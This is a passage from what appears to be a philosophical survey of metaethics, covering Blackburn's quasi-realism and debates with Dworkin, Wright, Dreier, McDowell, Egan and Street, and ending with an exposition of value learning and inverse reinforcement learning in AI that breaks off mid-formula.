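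Blackburn also turned the argument against Dworkin. If "It is objectively true that genocide is wrong" means no more than "Genocide is wrong", expressivists can sincerely say it. Yet Dworkin complained that expressivists want people to revise what they think. Blackburn concluded that Dworkin must still think the word "objectively" adds something, although he officially denied that it did.

### The puzzle about motivation

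Dworkin (1997) replied that an explanation has to solve some puzzle, and he examined the one that Blackburn had mentioned. Most people, he thought, believe all of the following:

- Moral judgements are beliefs about facts that do not depend on what anyone wants.
- Anyone who holds such a belief feels some pull to act on it, unless something is psychologically wrong with them.
- A belief about an independent fact never moves anyone by itself.

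A simple projectivist resolves the conflict by denying that moral judgements are beliefs about independent facts. Dworkin thought nobody could accept this solution, because nobody can believe that genocide would no longer be wicked if people stopped disapproving of it. Blackburn, as a quasi-realist, says that moral judgements are beliefs about independent facts, but Dworkin argued that he therefore does not resolve the conflict.

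Blackburn can answer by qualifying the claim that such beliefs never move anyone. The claim is true of beliefs like the detective's list, which is supposed to match what is already in the shopping cart. It need not be true of every state we call a belief, if the word also covers attitudes like Carol's disapproval. This answer changes what we think about one of the three claims, as Dworkin had demanded. But Blackburn must then say how Carol's state differs from the detective's, since he now calls them both beliefs about facts.

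Nick Zangwill suggested on Blackburn's behalf that the difference is causal. Frost causes people's beliefs about frost, whereas wrongness does not cause their beliefs about wrongness. Dworkin replied that realism in this sense is false of morality, but also of mathematics and everything else outside empirical science. He did not think it worth constructing a philosophical theory to refute people who believe in moral particles, which he called "morons". Dworkin's reply is also a fair answer to Blackburn's demand in 1985 for a mechanism connecting moral truths with moral beliefs. The lack of a mechanism shows that ethics is unlike weather forecasting, which few realists had denied.

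### Wright's marks of objectivity

The British philosopher Crispin Wright offered another way to describe the differences. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), he argued that sentences can be true or false if they only behave like statements, so that people can negate them and put them after "if", and have agreed standards for their use. Moral sentences meet these conditions, as do sentences about what is funny. But in *Comrades against Quietism* (1998), he compared truth with identity. The word "same" has one meaning, yet what makes this the same table as yesterday's differs from what makes two numbers the same. What makes a statement true may also vary from one subject to another, and Wright proposed several marks for identifying how it varies.

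| Mark | What it requires | Frost | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Command | When people disagree, and the question is not simply vague, at least one of them must have made some mistake in perceiving or thinking. | Yes. Someone looked carelessly or reasoned badly. | Probably not. They may just have different senses of humour. |
| Wide Cosmological Role | The facts help to explain many things besides people's beliefs about them. | Yes. Frost kills seedlings and bursts pipes. | Apparently not. A joke's being funny has effects only through people who find it funny. |
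| The Euthyphro Contrast | Even the best opinions detect the facts and do not help to settle them. | Yes. | Perhaps not. What the best judges find funny may partly settle what is funny. |

The last mark is named after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If a subject has none of these marks, a statement about it may be true simply because we have good grounds for it and would keep them however much more we learned. Wright called such statements superassertible. Superassertibility is close to Blackburn's M*, the set of attitudes that would survive every improvement.

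It is harder to apply the marks to ethics. Carol would forbid Bob to leave the harvest to sit with a lonely friend, and her neighbour would permit it. Blackburn said in his 1998 paper that to decide whether one of them has made a cognitive mistake, we have to ask whether the disagreement is better understood as a failure of imagination, sympathy or practical policy. He thought these considerations are the ones that suggest expressivism in the first place. McDowell would deny that we have to choose between these explanations, since he thinks a person with too little sympathy may fail to *see* what a friend needs. Cognitive Command therefore does not give the two men a neutral test, because they disagree about what counts as a cognitive fault.

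Dworkin described Wright's mark as requiring a fault that is evident from something besides a wrong answer to the moral question at issue. This requirement makes the test more neutral, but a moral realist might see no reason to meet it, because someone can be observant, well informed and logical and still be callous.

### What Blackburn and Wright disagreed about

Blackburn objected that Wright had made truth too easy, since people use grammatical statements to make promises, tell stories and speak in metaphors, and the rules for doing so have little to do with truth. Wright answered that a sentence may have a content that could be true even when nobody is asserting it. For example, someone who says "I name this ship the *Marie Celeste*" makes it true that the ship has that name, and a storyteller only pretends to assert what she says.

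Blackburn also preferred to say that there is one kind of truth and several kinds of proposition, some moral and some scientific. Wright could not see how this differed from his own view. If moral propositions relate to the world differently from those of physics, then what makes them true must differ too.

Wright's most serious complaint was about the purpose of quasi-realism. He understood Blackburn's early attempt to replace moral words with signs like H! and B!, but thought it could not handle conditionals. Since then Blackburn had aimed only to explain how people came to express moral thoughts in statements. Wright thought asking how they came to do so makes sense only if they could have expressed the same thoughts in some other form.

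That is too strict, because someone can ask how people came to have number words without showing that they could have done algebra without any. Blackburn's farmers begin with anger and pressure on one another, not with fully formed moral thoughts that lack a grammar. He has to explain how these beginnings developed into something people can state and argue about. But Wright was right that Blackburn cannot say why moral statements need a special explanation until he has said what realism is, and by then realism was becoming hard for him to define.

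### How minimalism spreads

James Dreier, the philosopher who invented the word "hiyo", gave this difficulty its usual name in 2004, the *problem of creeping minimalism*. It arises because the reasoning behind the fast route to truth does not stop at the word "true". Blackburn starts with a moral judgement and then seems entitled to all of the following:

1. Kicking dogs for fun is wrong.
2. It is true that kicking dogs for fun is wrong.
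3. It is a fact that kicking dogs for fun is wrong.
4. Kicking dogs for fun has the property of being wrong.
5. The sentence "Kicking dogs for fun is wrong" describes it as wrong.
6. Anyone who sincerely accepts that sentence believes that kicking dogs for fun is wrong.

None of these seems to demand more of the world than the first. But expressivists used to explain their position by denying that there are moral facts and properties, that moral sentences describe anything, and that moral judgements are beliefs. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, shows how far Blackburn has moved from those denials. The American philosopher Richard Boyd had defined moral realism by three theses, roughly that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way to find it. Blackburn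 wrote of them in 2015, "I agree to all these claims".

A realist may answer that she means something stronger by "true" and "fact". She might hold, for instance, that a true statement must correspond to a piece of reality in a sense that minimalists leave out. Blackburn does not think there is any such sense, so he cannot accept her way of describing the difference between them.

### Dreier's remedy

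Dreier suggested that the two sides differ over what explains moral belief. Take the statement "Carol believes that Bob acted wrongly", and ask each of them to complete this sentence:

> Carol's believing that Bob acted wrongly consists in nothing more than …

Blackburn would explain what Carol's belief consists in by citing her anger, her readiness to blame Bob and the pressure she puts on other people, without mentioning wrongness. A realist would say that her belief involves a relation to wrongness, much as a belief about frost involves a relation to frost. Both can agree that there is a property of wrongness, so minimalism about the word "property" does not remove this difference.

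In 2008 the American philosopher Matthew Chrisman objected that realists also have to explain false beliefs. Suppose someone believes that dogfighting is permissible. Dogfighting is not permissible, so his belief cannot consist in a relation to the fact that it is. As Simpson points out, the realist can say instead that he is related to the *property* of being permissible, which other acts have. But this does not help with error theorists, who think that moral beliefs are meant to describe the world but that nothing has the properties they attribute. A belief can also represent something that does not exist, as when the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan.

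Simpson therefore recommends asking whether Carol's belief is about Bob's wrongdoing *because* it represents something. Realists and error theorists think so. An expressivist can agree that the belief represents Bob as having acted wrongly, but explains in some other way why it has that content. This test is an improvement, since it correctly groups error theorists with realists. Simpson notes that it solves only part of the problem, because an expressivist also has to show that he keeps the advantages he claimed over realism, which is much harder.

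Minimalism might spread to "because" as well. In everyday conversation Blackburn can say that Carol condemned Bob because he acted wrongly. Unlike a realist, he can say this and still think that we could explain her condemnation completely without mentioning wrongness. The remedy still works if the question is whether an explanation *has* to mention wrongness.

Realists who think of themselves as defending a claim about what exists may still find it odd that the dispute should depend on a theory of moral belief. Some recent writers conclude that no description of the dispute will satisfy both minimalists and these realists. Dreier himself became less attached to a single answer. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) he surveys several ways of distinguishing the two positions and allows that different ones are best for different purposes. That seems right, since two people can have a real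 disagreement even if they can't agree on how to describe it.

### Where the remedy leaves McDowell

McDowell's no-priority view holds that we can understand a value and the response suited to it only together. This view does not fit neatly on either side of Dreier's distinction.

| | To say what it is to think an act wrong, must we mention wrongness? | To say what wrongness is, must we mention people's responses? |
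|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | No. | He thinks this is a moral question about which acts are wrong, and responses matter only in some cases. |
| A realist like Boyd | Yes. | No. |
| McDowell | Yes. | Yes. |

On Dreier's test McDowell seems to belong with the realists, but for an unusual reason. He thinks that we may be unable to say which attitude moral disapproval is without using the idea of wrongness, as he argued about amusement in 1987. He does not think that wrongness produces moral beliefs the way frost produces beliefs about frost.

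This reason is not enough to establish realism. We cannot say what fear of ghosts is without using the word "ghost", but no ghost helps to explain the fear. Similarly, we might need the *concept* of wrongness to describe Carol's state of mind even if wrongness itself explained nothing. McDowell has to add, as he did about Ann's fear of the bull, that we make sense of Carol's condemnation by saying that Bob really did act wrongly.

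Blackburn would explain Carol's condemnation of Bob by citing Bob's promise and his laziness. McDowell would reply that these facts make sense of her condemnation only if we also see them as reasons to condemn him. Blackburn does see them that way, but he thinks that in doing so he shares Carol's attitude and adds nothing to the explanation of it. Dreier's remedy therefore identifies a disagreement that minimalism does not remove. This disagreement is narrower than their original dispute, because both agree that Bob acted wrongly, that this is true, and that Carol would be mistaken to deny it.

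### Objectivity without special objects

Other philosophers have defended the objectivity of ethics while avoiding both expressivism and the strange entities that Mackie objected to. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Ethics without Ontology* (2004) that a statement can be objectively true without describing any special objects. For example, an argument can be valid, and anyone who denies this can be mistaken, even though "valid" does not name an object. Putnam thought that philosophers who invented moral objects to make moral statements true, and those who rejected moral truth because they could not find such objects, both assumed that moral truth requires them. He had also argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that scientists rely on values when they judge a theory simple or coherent. If such judgements can be objective, then a value judgement can be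 objective.

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, gave a more detailed account in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He treated being a reason as a relation between four things: a fact, a person, the person's circumstances, and an action or attitude. For example, the coming rain is a reason for Bob to go to Ann's field today. Scanlon thought that each subject has its own standards for settling what is true, and that no other standards apply unless the subject's claims conflict with those of another subject. Medicine can refute people who believe in witches because they make claims about what causes illness, but a claim about Bob's reasons does not conflict with anything in physics.

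Blackburn can accept much of this, since he never posited special moral objects either. But he would ask what it is to believe that the rain gives Bob a reason. Scanlon thought that it is an ordinary belief, and that a rational person is someone who is normally moved to act by such beliefs. An expressivist thinks that the disposition to be moved is part of what makes it a belief about reasons. So Scanlon and Blackburn also disagree about how to explain a state of mind.

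Scanlon's standard also has a drawback. The boy whose uncles took him to dogfights belongs to a group with its own standards of what is creditable. Nothing in physics conflicts with those standards, so Scanlon has to reject them by moral argument, as McDowell and Blackburn do. Putnam and Scanlon show that moral objectivity does not require moral objects, but not that every well-organised way of evaluating things is objective.

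### Price on McDowell, and on all discourse

The Australian philosopher Huw Price argues that McDowell stands closer to expressivists than he admits. McDowell warned against looking at a practice from "sideways on", as if we could step outside it and check whether its words match the world. Price agrees that we cannot do this. But we can also look at a practice as an anthropologist would, and ask what people do with certain words and why they came to have them, without comparing the words with anything. Blackburn's account of the farmers is an explanation of this kind, and McDowell had conceded in 1987 that such explanations are worth looking for. McDowell rejects the demand that moral words match something in a world without values, but expressivists don't make that demand.

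This is persuasive about the farmers but less persuasive about present-day moral judgement. Price's anthropologist hopes to describe what people do with the word "wrong" without taking part in their moral thinking. McDowell's argument about the word "cruel" shows that he doubted an outsider could understand such a word without trying to see its point.

Price then goes further than Blackburn and proposes that philosophers should explain *all* discourse by its use, including talk about frost and electrons, a position called global expressivism. Price argues that expressivists about ethics cannot avoid it. If minimalists are right that "represents" has too little content to explain what words mean, that is as true in physics as in ethics. And if expressivists can explain how moral sentences can be statements without relying on representation, the same kind of explanation may work for every other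 statement. Global expressivism would remove the contrast McDowell disliked most, between sciences that describe the world and an ethics that only seems to.

Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, argues that neither of Price's arguments succeeds. The example of frost shows why someone might want to resist them. Blackburn, as quoted in Simpson's earlier paper, thinks that a pragmatist explanation of a way of talking must not mention the things people are talking about. He can explain talk of wrongness this way, by describing needs, promises and anger, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain why the villagers have a word for frost without mentioning frost.

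Price allows for the difference by distinguishing two senses of "representation". A state may track something in the environment, as a thermometer tracks temperature, or it may play a part in reasoning, as every statement does. Moral judgements represent in the second sense as fully as judgements about frost do, even if they do not represent in the first. McDowell could welcome the claim about the second sense. He would object only if someone concluded that judgements that do not track the environment are less objective, and neither Price nor Blackburn has to draw that conclusion.

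## Moral error, contingency and creatures with different needs, since 2002

Blackburn thinks moral judgements express attitudes, even if they can be objective without tracking anything in the environment, and people might have had different attitudes. In *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*, the British philosopher A. W. Moore (2002) argued that if an ethic reflects the attitudes of the people who hold it, then different attitudes should produce different ethics, "each with an equal claim to truth", which is one of the things people mean by relativism. Moore left open how much this would matter. It might mean only that there could be a rival to the human ethic, or it might help to legitimise the ethics of human groups now in conflict. But he thought Blackburn had to allow some such variation, since otherwise it would be hollow to say that an ethic reflects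 anybody's attitudes.

### Creatures that never needed one another

Hume's farmers had a reason to care about promises because neither could harvest his corn alone. Suppose there are intelligent sea creatures, the solitaries, that have never needed help. Each can feed and defend itself from the day it hatches. Groups attract sharks, so the creatures that kept apart left more young, and solitaries now find company unpleasant. The young learn to talk by overhearing the adults, who jeer at any solitary that helps another or tolerates being helped. It is doubtful that a language could arise this way, but the example requires only that we can imagine such creatures.

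A solitary called Mott passes another whose arm is trapped under a rock on the sea floor. The trapped solitary is in pain, no sharks are nearby, and Mott could free it in a moment. He swims on, and the other solitaries think he did well. They condemn helpers and anyone who tolerates helpers, so their attitudes reach the top of Blackburn's staircase, and Blackburn has little reason to deny that they have an ethic.

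Blackburn replies to Moore that "equal claim" is itself a moral verdict. Anyone who says that Mott's ethic has as good a claim to truth as Carol's implies that swimming on was no worse than freeing the creature. Carol rejects that, because she thinks Mott acted wrongly. Both she and the relativist are using their own standards. Blackburn can accept that different attitudes explain the two opinions without accepting that the opinions are equally good.

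Critics also accuse reductive realists, who think that wrongness is a natural property, of relativism. They object that, on this view, Carol's word "wrong" and Mott's might name different properties, so that both speak truly. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer this charge as quasi-realists do, and suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If Streumer is right, Blackburn's reply to the charge of relativism is good but gives him no advantage over reductive realists.

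### What the relativist, Blackburn and McDowell say about Mott

A relativist would say that Mott acted wrongly by human standards and rightly by those of the solitaries, and that there is nothing more to say. The relativist then need not claim that a whole species has overlooked something. But suppose Carol dives in to free the trapped creature and Mott blocks her way. She thinks he ought to let her pass, he thinks he ought not to, and they cannot both get what they want. If each is only reporting what a certain code allows, it is hard to see what they disagree about.

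In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams defended a more careful version, which he called the relativism of distance. He thought there was little point in calling an outlook right or wrong if nobody in one's own society could live by it. No human could live as a solitary does, so Carol need not ask whether to adopt Mott's ethic. But she still has to decide whether to push past him, and for that she needs a view about whether the creature's pain matters more than Mott's objections.

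Blackburn would agree with Carol and say, as he did about the people who kick dogs, that Mott ignores the pain of another creature. He could add that whether to blame Mott is a separate question. People think it is bad for a mouse when a cat plays with it, but they do not resent the cat, and a creature that cannot feel sympathy may be more like the cat than like a callous man. But Blackburn cannot offer Mott a reason that appeals to anything Mott already cares about. When Carol criticised the villagers' hatred of outsiders, she could rely on their own belief that nobody deserves blame for what he cannot help. The solitaries may have no such belief, and telling them about the benefits of cooperation would not help, because they have done perfectly well without it.

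McDowell would say that the creature's pain is a reason to free it, whether or not any solitary can recognise this. He had already said that a wolf with a different upbringing might be unmoved by a reason to hunt fairly. But on his account, people come to recognise reasons through the second nature their upbringing gives them, and the solitaries have something similar. Their young learn from the jeering what counts as shameful, and can soon tell when a remark about the weather is really a request for help. Mott could say that his upbringing had opened his eyes to how contemptible it is to depend on others.

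The boy whose uncles took him to dogfights raised the same difficulty, but McDowell had more to say about him. The boy is human and needs other people, and someone probably taught him to be loyal or to pity a friend, so he has something to start from if he begins to have doubts. McDowell also relied on how human beings normally mature. A solitary that matures normally becomes indifferent to the pain of others, so McDowell cannot say that Mott has failed to develop as members of his species should. He can only say that Mott is blind to a reason and point to the trapped creature to show what the reason is, which is a reasonable reply but one that Blackburn can give too.

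In 1999 Blackburn argued that sensibility theorists are more exposed to relativism than he is, because they depend on a more substantive notion of truth. This would be a good objection if McDowell thought that a moral truth was something beyond what good moral reasoning supports, but he had said in 1987 that a fact is just what a true sentence states. He can therefore call Mott mistaken without a more substantive notion of truth than Blackburn's.

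Ross and Turner trace the quarrel between the two theories to a deep disagreement about reduction, or whether philosophers can explain values in other terms. They see Blackburn's charge of complacency as an attempt to win this quarrel with a moral consideration that nobody disputes. The example of the solitaries suggests that he cannot win it this way, since Blackburn and McDowell condemn Mott on the same grounds and are equally unlikely to persuade him.

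### Egan's argument

It is harder to say what Carol may think about herself. A passenger checking the road for the driver may say, "I don't think any cars are coming, but I might be mistaken." People also say that they might be mistaken in their moral opinions. When Carol says this, Blackburn takes her to mean that she might change her mind if she had more of the qualities she admires, such as sensitivity and imagination. In *Ruling Passions* he said it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that only other people lack them.

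Egan accepted that this account explains many ordinary doubts, but argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that it fails for one kind of error. He called a belief *stable* if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out that this definition is ambiguous when the changes come in a series. The believer might endorse them all now, endorse them all in retrospect, or endorse each one when it happens. Ridge prefers the last reading, because the believer has no rational way of giving up a belief that is stable in this sense.

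A *fundamental* error is a belief that is stable and false. Egan's argument, applied to Carol and Mott, runs as follows:

1. A moral belief is mistaken only if some course of improvements would lead the believer to abandon it.
2. When Carol thinks about her own beliefs, the improvements are the changes she would endorse.
3. So Carol can know, without examining any of her beliefs, that none of them is both stable and mistaken. Egan called this *first-person immunity*.
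4. When Carol thinks about Mott's beliefs, the improvements are still the changes that *she* would endorse, and he may reject them all. So his beliefs can be both stable and mistaken. Egan called this possibility *fundamental fallibility*.
5. But nobody has a guarantee, prior to any evidence, against a kind of moral error that other people can make. Egan called this principle *no smugness*.

The third and fourth steps together conflict with the fifth. The position looks even stranger if Mott becomes a quasi-realist, because he will then conclude that he is the one with the guarantee. Derek Parfit and Scanlon endorsed versions of Egan's objection.

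Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims:

- If nothing that Carol could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine her belief, then it is true.
- If nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine her belief, then it is true.

Egan needs the first claim to derive first-person immunity from Blackburn's account, but Blackburn accepted only the second. The second applies equally to Carol and Mott, so it gives Carol no special position. Blackburn therefore rejected step 2, and with it first-person immunity. He also said that expressivists, as such, have no theory of what moral error is. He considered this a normative question, and thought "instability" would be a poor answer for anyone without pragmatist leanings. This is more cautious than his 1984 proposal, which explained truth as the limit of improvement.

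### What state of mind is the doubt?

Sebastian Köhler answered in 2015 that Blackburn had still not said what Carol would be thinking if she thought she might be fundamentally mistaken. A realist can say she believes her opinion may not match the moral facts. An expressivist has to describe the doubt without relying on moral facts, and *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) sets out what the description would have to include. Carol believes that her opinion will survive every change she considers an improvement. She also approves of a certain process of change that she believes her opinion might not survive. But if the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements, she seems to contradict herself. Köhler therefore rejected none of Egan's premises and thought the argument worked in this form.

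Ridge replied that Carol can believe that her opinion *will* survive while admitting that it *might* not, just as someone can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and still recognise a small chance that it won't. Carol would contradict herself only if she were certain that her opinion was stable, and Ridge thought that anyone so certain would be smug whatever her theory of ethics. He therefore rejected first-person immunity for everybody who is less than certain, and thought that for the few who are certain, such immunity is no objection to expressivism.

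In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), Lenman argued that Egan's worry becomes less serious once we consider what kind of vice smugness is. The people we ordinarily call smug don't listen to others and are too pleased with their own opinions. Carol may have neither fault, even if her theory commits her to something peculiar about her stable beliefs.

Bex-Priestley agrees that Carol may be a humble person, but thinks that Ridge has changed the subject. Egan's "smugness" is a belief in a special guarantee, whereas Ridge was describing misplaced certainty. Moreover, Carol does not have to be certain that any of her opinions is stable in order to ask what would follow if one were. According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist has to accept this conditional:

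> Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.

No realist would accept it. Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realists cannot vindicate everything a realist can say about morality, because a realist can say "Perhaps my judgement is stable and false" and an expressivist cannot. He sees three ways of living with this result:

- Carol could deny that anyone is fundamentally mistaken, because everybody's improvements would eventually lead to the same place. Mott would then have some route to sympathy that he himself would endorse.
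- She could deny it because truth is relative, so that Mott's stable opinions are true for him.
- She could reject the principle of no smugness, and accept that she has a guarantee which she cannot extend to Mott.

Bex-Priestley chooses the last. He cannot believe that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who thinks it right to torture people, speaks the truth, and he sees no reason to expect that Caligula would ever give up that view. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since it means only that Carol can correct her mistakes in ways she would accept, not that any particular opinion of hers is right. She can believe that her neighbours are equally able to correct theirs, because she has met them and found that they think much as she does.

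Köhler's argument depends on the claim that the changes Carol approves of are the same as the changes she considers improvements. But people can approve of a quality without being able to recognise what would give it to them. A man may sincerely want to be a better listener and yet take every lesson in listening as an insult. His low opinion of his wife's ideas would survive every change he would recognise as an improvement, even though he would lose it if he became a better listener. Carol can likewise approve of being more sympathetic, think she might not recognise what would make her so, and suspect that she would lose one of her present opinions if she were. This state of mind seems coherent, and it gives Blackburn's distinction between the two claims the support that Köhler thought it lacked.

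Carol finds it harder to doubt whether she admires the right qualities. She thinks Mott's trouble is that he sees nothing good in sympathy, and she may be just as indifferent to some other virtue. She can approve in general of having whatever virtues a good judge would have, but this tells her almost nothing about what to hope for or fear. A realist with the same suspicion cannot name the missing virtue either. But she can say that her suspicion is true if there is a moral fact she lacks the means to discover, whereas the expressivist has to explain the suspicion by a very thin kind of approval.

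An expressivist might also say that when two reasonable outlooks differ fundamentally, it is indeterminate which of them is mistaken. This helps with the disagreement between Carol and the neighbour who would let Bob leave the harvest to sit with a lonely friend, because neither has to claim a guarantee that the other lacks. It helps less with Mott, unless Carol is willing to call his outlook reasonable.

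### Street's dilemma

Carol knows that she and Mott differ because her ancestors did better if they cared about one another, while his did better if they kept apart. The American philosopher Street argued in 2006 that a history like this creates a dilemma for realists. If natural selection shaped our values in ways that had nothing to do with the moral truths, we are right only by luck, if at all. The alternative is that selection led our ancestors towards the truths, presumably because knowing them was useful. Street thought this was bad science. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and we can explain this without supposing that they had grasped a truth about what children deserve. Her main target was the realist who thinks that values are irreducible and cause nothing.

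In 2011 Street extended the dilemma to quasi-realists. Carol says that leaving the creature trapped would be wrong even if everyone approved, while Mott says it would be fine even if everyone condemned it. Both believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Street argued that anyone who believes this, whether she calls herself a realist or a quasi-realist, can ask whether selection led her towards those truths or away from them. On this argument, Carol could not reassure herself by using some of her values to criticise others, in the manner of Neurath's sailors, because if her values were badly wrong to begin with, she might only make them more consistent.

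Blackburn thought that Street had misunderstood what Carol and Mott agree about. Two people can agree that John said something true at breakfast while having different remarks in mind. Similarly, Carol and Mott each hold some particular moral opinion and would apply it even to a world in which people thought otherwise. They do not both believe in a further, independent moral truth that any creature with a history might be unable to discover. Blackburn compared Street's reasoning to an old argument for general scepticism, that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they might always do so.

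To find out whether evolution led us towards moral truths, he proposed looking at particular truths and asking how we came to appreciate them. For example, happiness is better than misery. Evolution presumably helped to make us prefer happiness, so in this case it led us to a truth. The same goes for sympathy and the ability to keep promises.

Street had anticipated this kind of reply. She admitted that we also have to rely on our senses to explain why we are good at noticing solid objects. But that explanation depends on the objects being there, since creatures that failed to notice logs tripped over them. To explain why creatures value survival, we need only say that those who valued it survived more often, and this explanation holds whether or not survival is really good. Blackburn accepted this difference but denied that it gives anyone a reason for doubt, because quasi-realists never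 claimed that we detect values as we detect logs.

This reply defends Carol's right to rely on her moral opinions, but Mott could use it too. He could say that dependence is despicable, and that selection led his ancestors to this truth by making them despise it. Carol will answer that he is wrong, and she may be right, but the reply doesn't show which of them has been lucky. Street has compared people who trust their evolved values to someone who insists that she has won a lottery without having seen the result. The comparison assumes that every possible ethic is about equally likely to be true at the outset, like tickets in a lottery, and Carol has no reason to accept this. She thinks it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, but Mott has his own view of which ethic is likely to be true.

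Bex-Priestley offers the expressivist a further answer, which is that if Carol cannot coherently believe that she is cut off from the moral truth, she does not have to refute a sceptic who says she might be. However, Mott would be in the same position if he were an expressivist, so the need to trust oneself does not favour either of them. The argument shows at most which doubts they can coherently have. Bex-Priestley would add that Carol is a decent judge because she is sensitive to things like pain, not because she is Carol, but that is again a moral claim, which Mott rejects.

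Blackburn also turned the dilemma against Street's own theory. Street is a constructivist, who thinks that what is valuable for a creature depends on what follows from the things it already values. She allows that people can make mistakes, because they may not have seen what follows. Blackburn argued that she therefore also accepts that something might be wrong even if everybody thought otherwise, and so faces her own dilemma. In his view, her argument would force any moral philosopher to do one of three things:

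- deny that contingent forces shaped our moral responses
- deny that there has been any moral progress since the days of bear-baiting
- become a complete sceptic

Street can reply that, on her theory, a truth may be independent of what Carol currently *believes* but not of everything she *values*, which explains how her values could lead her to it. This avoids the dilemma, but if Mott's values are fully consistent and sympathy does not follow from any of them, Street has to say that he made no mistake when he swam on. Her position on the solitaries is therefore close to the relativist's.

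### How much explanation the quasi-realist owes

Gibbard replied to Street in the same volume in 2011. He accepted that her argument defeats what he called *vast* realism, which holds moral beliefs to the standards we apply to beliefs about our surroundings, so that nobody can claim moral knowledge without a scientific explanation of how people come to track the moral facts. But he thought that a quasi-realist has to imitate only a more modest, *tempered* realism. The tempered realist agrees that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, but denies that we need such an explanation before we can know them, or that the most basic ones could be forever unknowable to us.

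But Gibbard seems to have designed this exemption to avoid the problem, so he would need to show that moral facts deserve it for some other reason. It would help if there were other facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion and that people can know without such an explanation. The facts of arithmetic are the obvious candidates, since numbers do not physically affect anyone, although philosophers disagree about whether mathematicians owe an explanation too. Gibbard can also appeal to his own theory. If moral judgements are like plans, Carol does not arrive at one by detecting something, so there is no reason to look for a means of detection. But this reply brings back her disagreement with Mott, because he has his own plans.

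Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, doubts that the evolutionary origins of our values can settle much about metaethics. He argues that Street fails to distinguish two largely independent lines of argument in her work. The example of the solitaries supports his doubt in one respect. Carol is troubled that a creature as clever and consistent as she is could disagree with her and never find a reason to change its mind. She would have the same difficulty if Mott's ancestors had learned their contempt for helpers from a persuasive poet instead of evolving it. Blackburn too thought it made no difference whether biology or culture had shaped our attitudes.

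McDowell needs an exemption like Gibbard's, since he too denies that people detect reasons the way they detect frost. He can explain Carol's belief that she should free the creature the same way he explained Ann's fear of the bull, by saying there is good reason for it. But when he adds that Mott's contempt for helpers has no such explanation, he relies on the moral judgement that Mott rejects.

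## What a value-learning system acquires

Evolution and upbringing gave Carol and Mott their values without anyone planning the result, but engineers who want a machine to act well have to give it a standard on purpose. McDowell doubted that anyone could write down a virtuous person's view of how to live as a set of rules, and many engineers have reached a similar conclusion. They use *value learning*, in which a machine infers what to pursue from what people do, which answers they prefer or what they have written. Researchers call the goal *value alignment*. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on it and found its definitions diverse and often shallow.

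Blackburn compared a sensibility to a device, and value learning builds something like one. We can therefore ask to what extent the finished machine has a standard.

### Inferring what someone wants from what she does

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The machine then learns by trial and error a *policy* (a rule for what to do in every situation) that yields as much reward as possible over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

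Suppose a farm machine watches Carol during the harvest so that it can help her. It needs an assumption about how her actions depend on what she wants. A common one is that she takes better actions more often. If the machine assumed instead that she always takes the best action, a single slip would mislead it. In the common model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she can expect from taking it. If helping Ann has a Q of 2 and staying at home has a Q of 1, Carol will help about 2.7 times as often as she stays at home.

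Carol would behave the same way if the two numbers were 102 and 101. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's policy reveals only the differences between the Qs. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, the machine has 30 rewards to find. But it has only 20 independent facts about how often Carol takes each action, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. Someone has to supply ten more facts, for instance by specifying the reward for one action in each situation.

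Watching Carol for longer does not help the machine. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), certain changes to a reward function leave behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose that Carol counts a reward an hour from now as worth 0.9 of the same reward now. We could add to her reward function a bonus of 4.5 for entering a field, a penalty of 0.5 for each further hour she stays, and a penalty of 5 for leaving. If she leaves after an hour, the leaving penalty counts as 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 when she enters, which cancels the bonus. The additions also cancel if she stays longer. The new function values entering, staying in and leaving fields differently, but someone who had it would do everything Carol does.

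Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the standard models cannot guarantee a good result if the machine is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future. The example suggests why. If the machine uses 0.91 instead of 0.9, an hour in the field seems to be worth −0.05 to Carol, and if the added bonuses and charges were a thousand times larger, the figure would be −50. The theorem is about the worst case, and Skalse and Abate also found that on the more forgiving models the ambiguity is low as long as the machine acts in the same surroundings where it learned.

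People may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a machine that assumes only that people's choices come close to the best ones in the long run. The machine can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but it can't learn anything general about how they rank the other actions.

### Comparisons and written principles

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers to the same question. A program then learns to give each answer a score, r, using this formula:

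> probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

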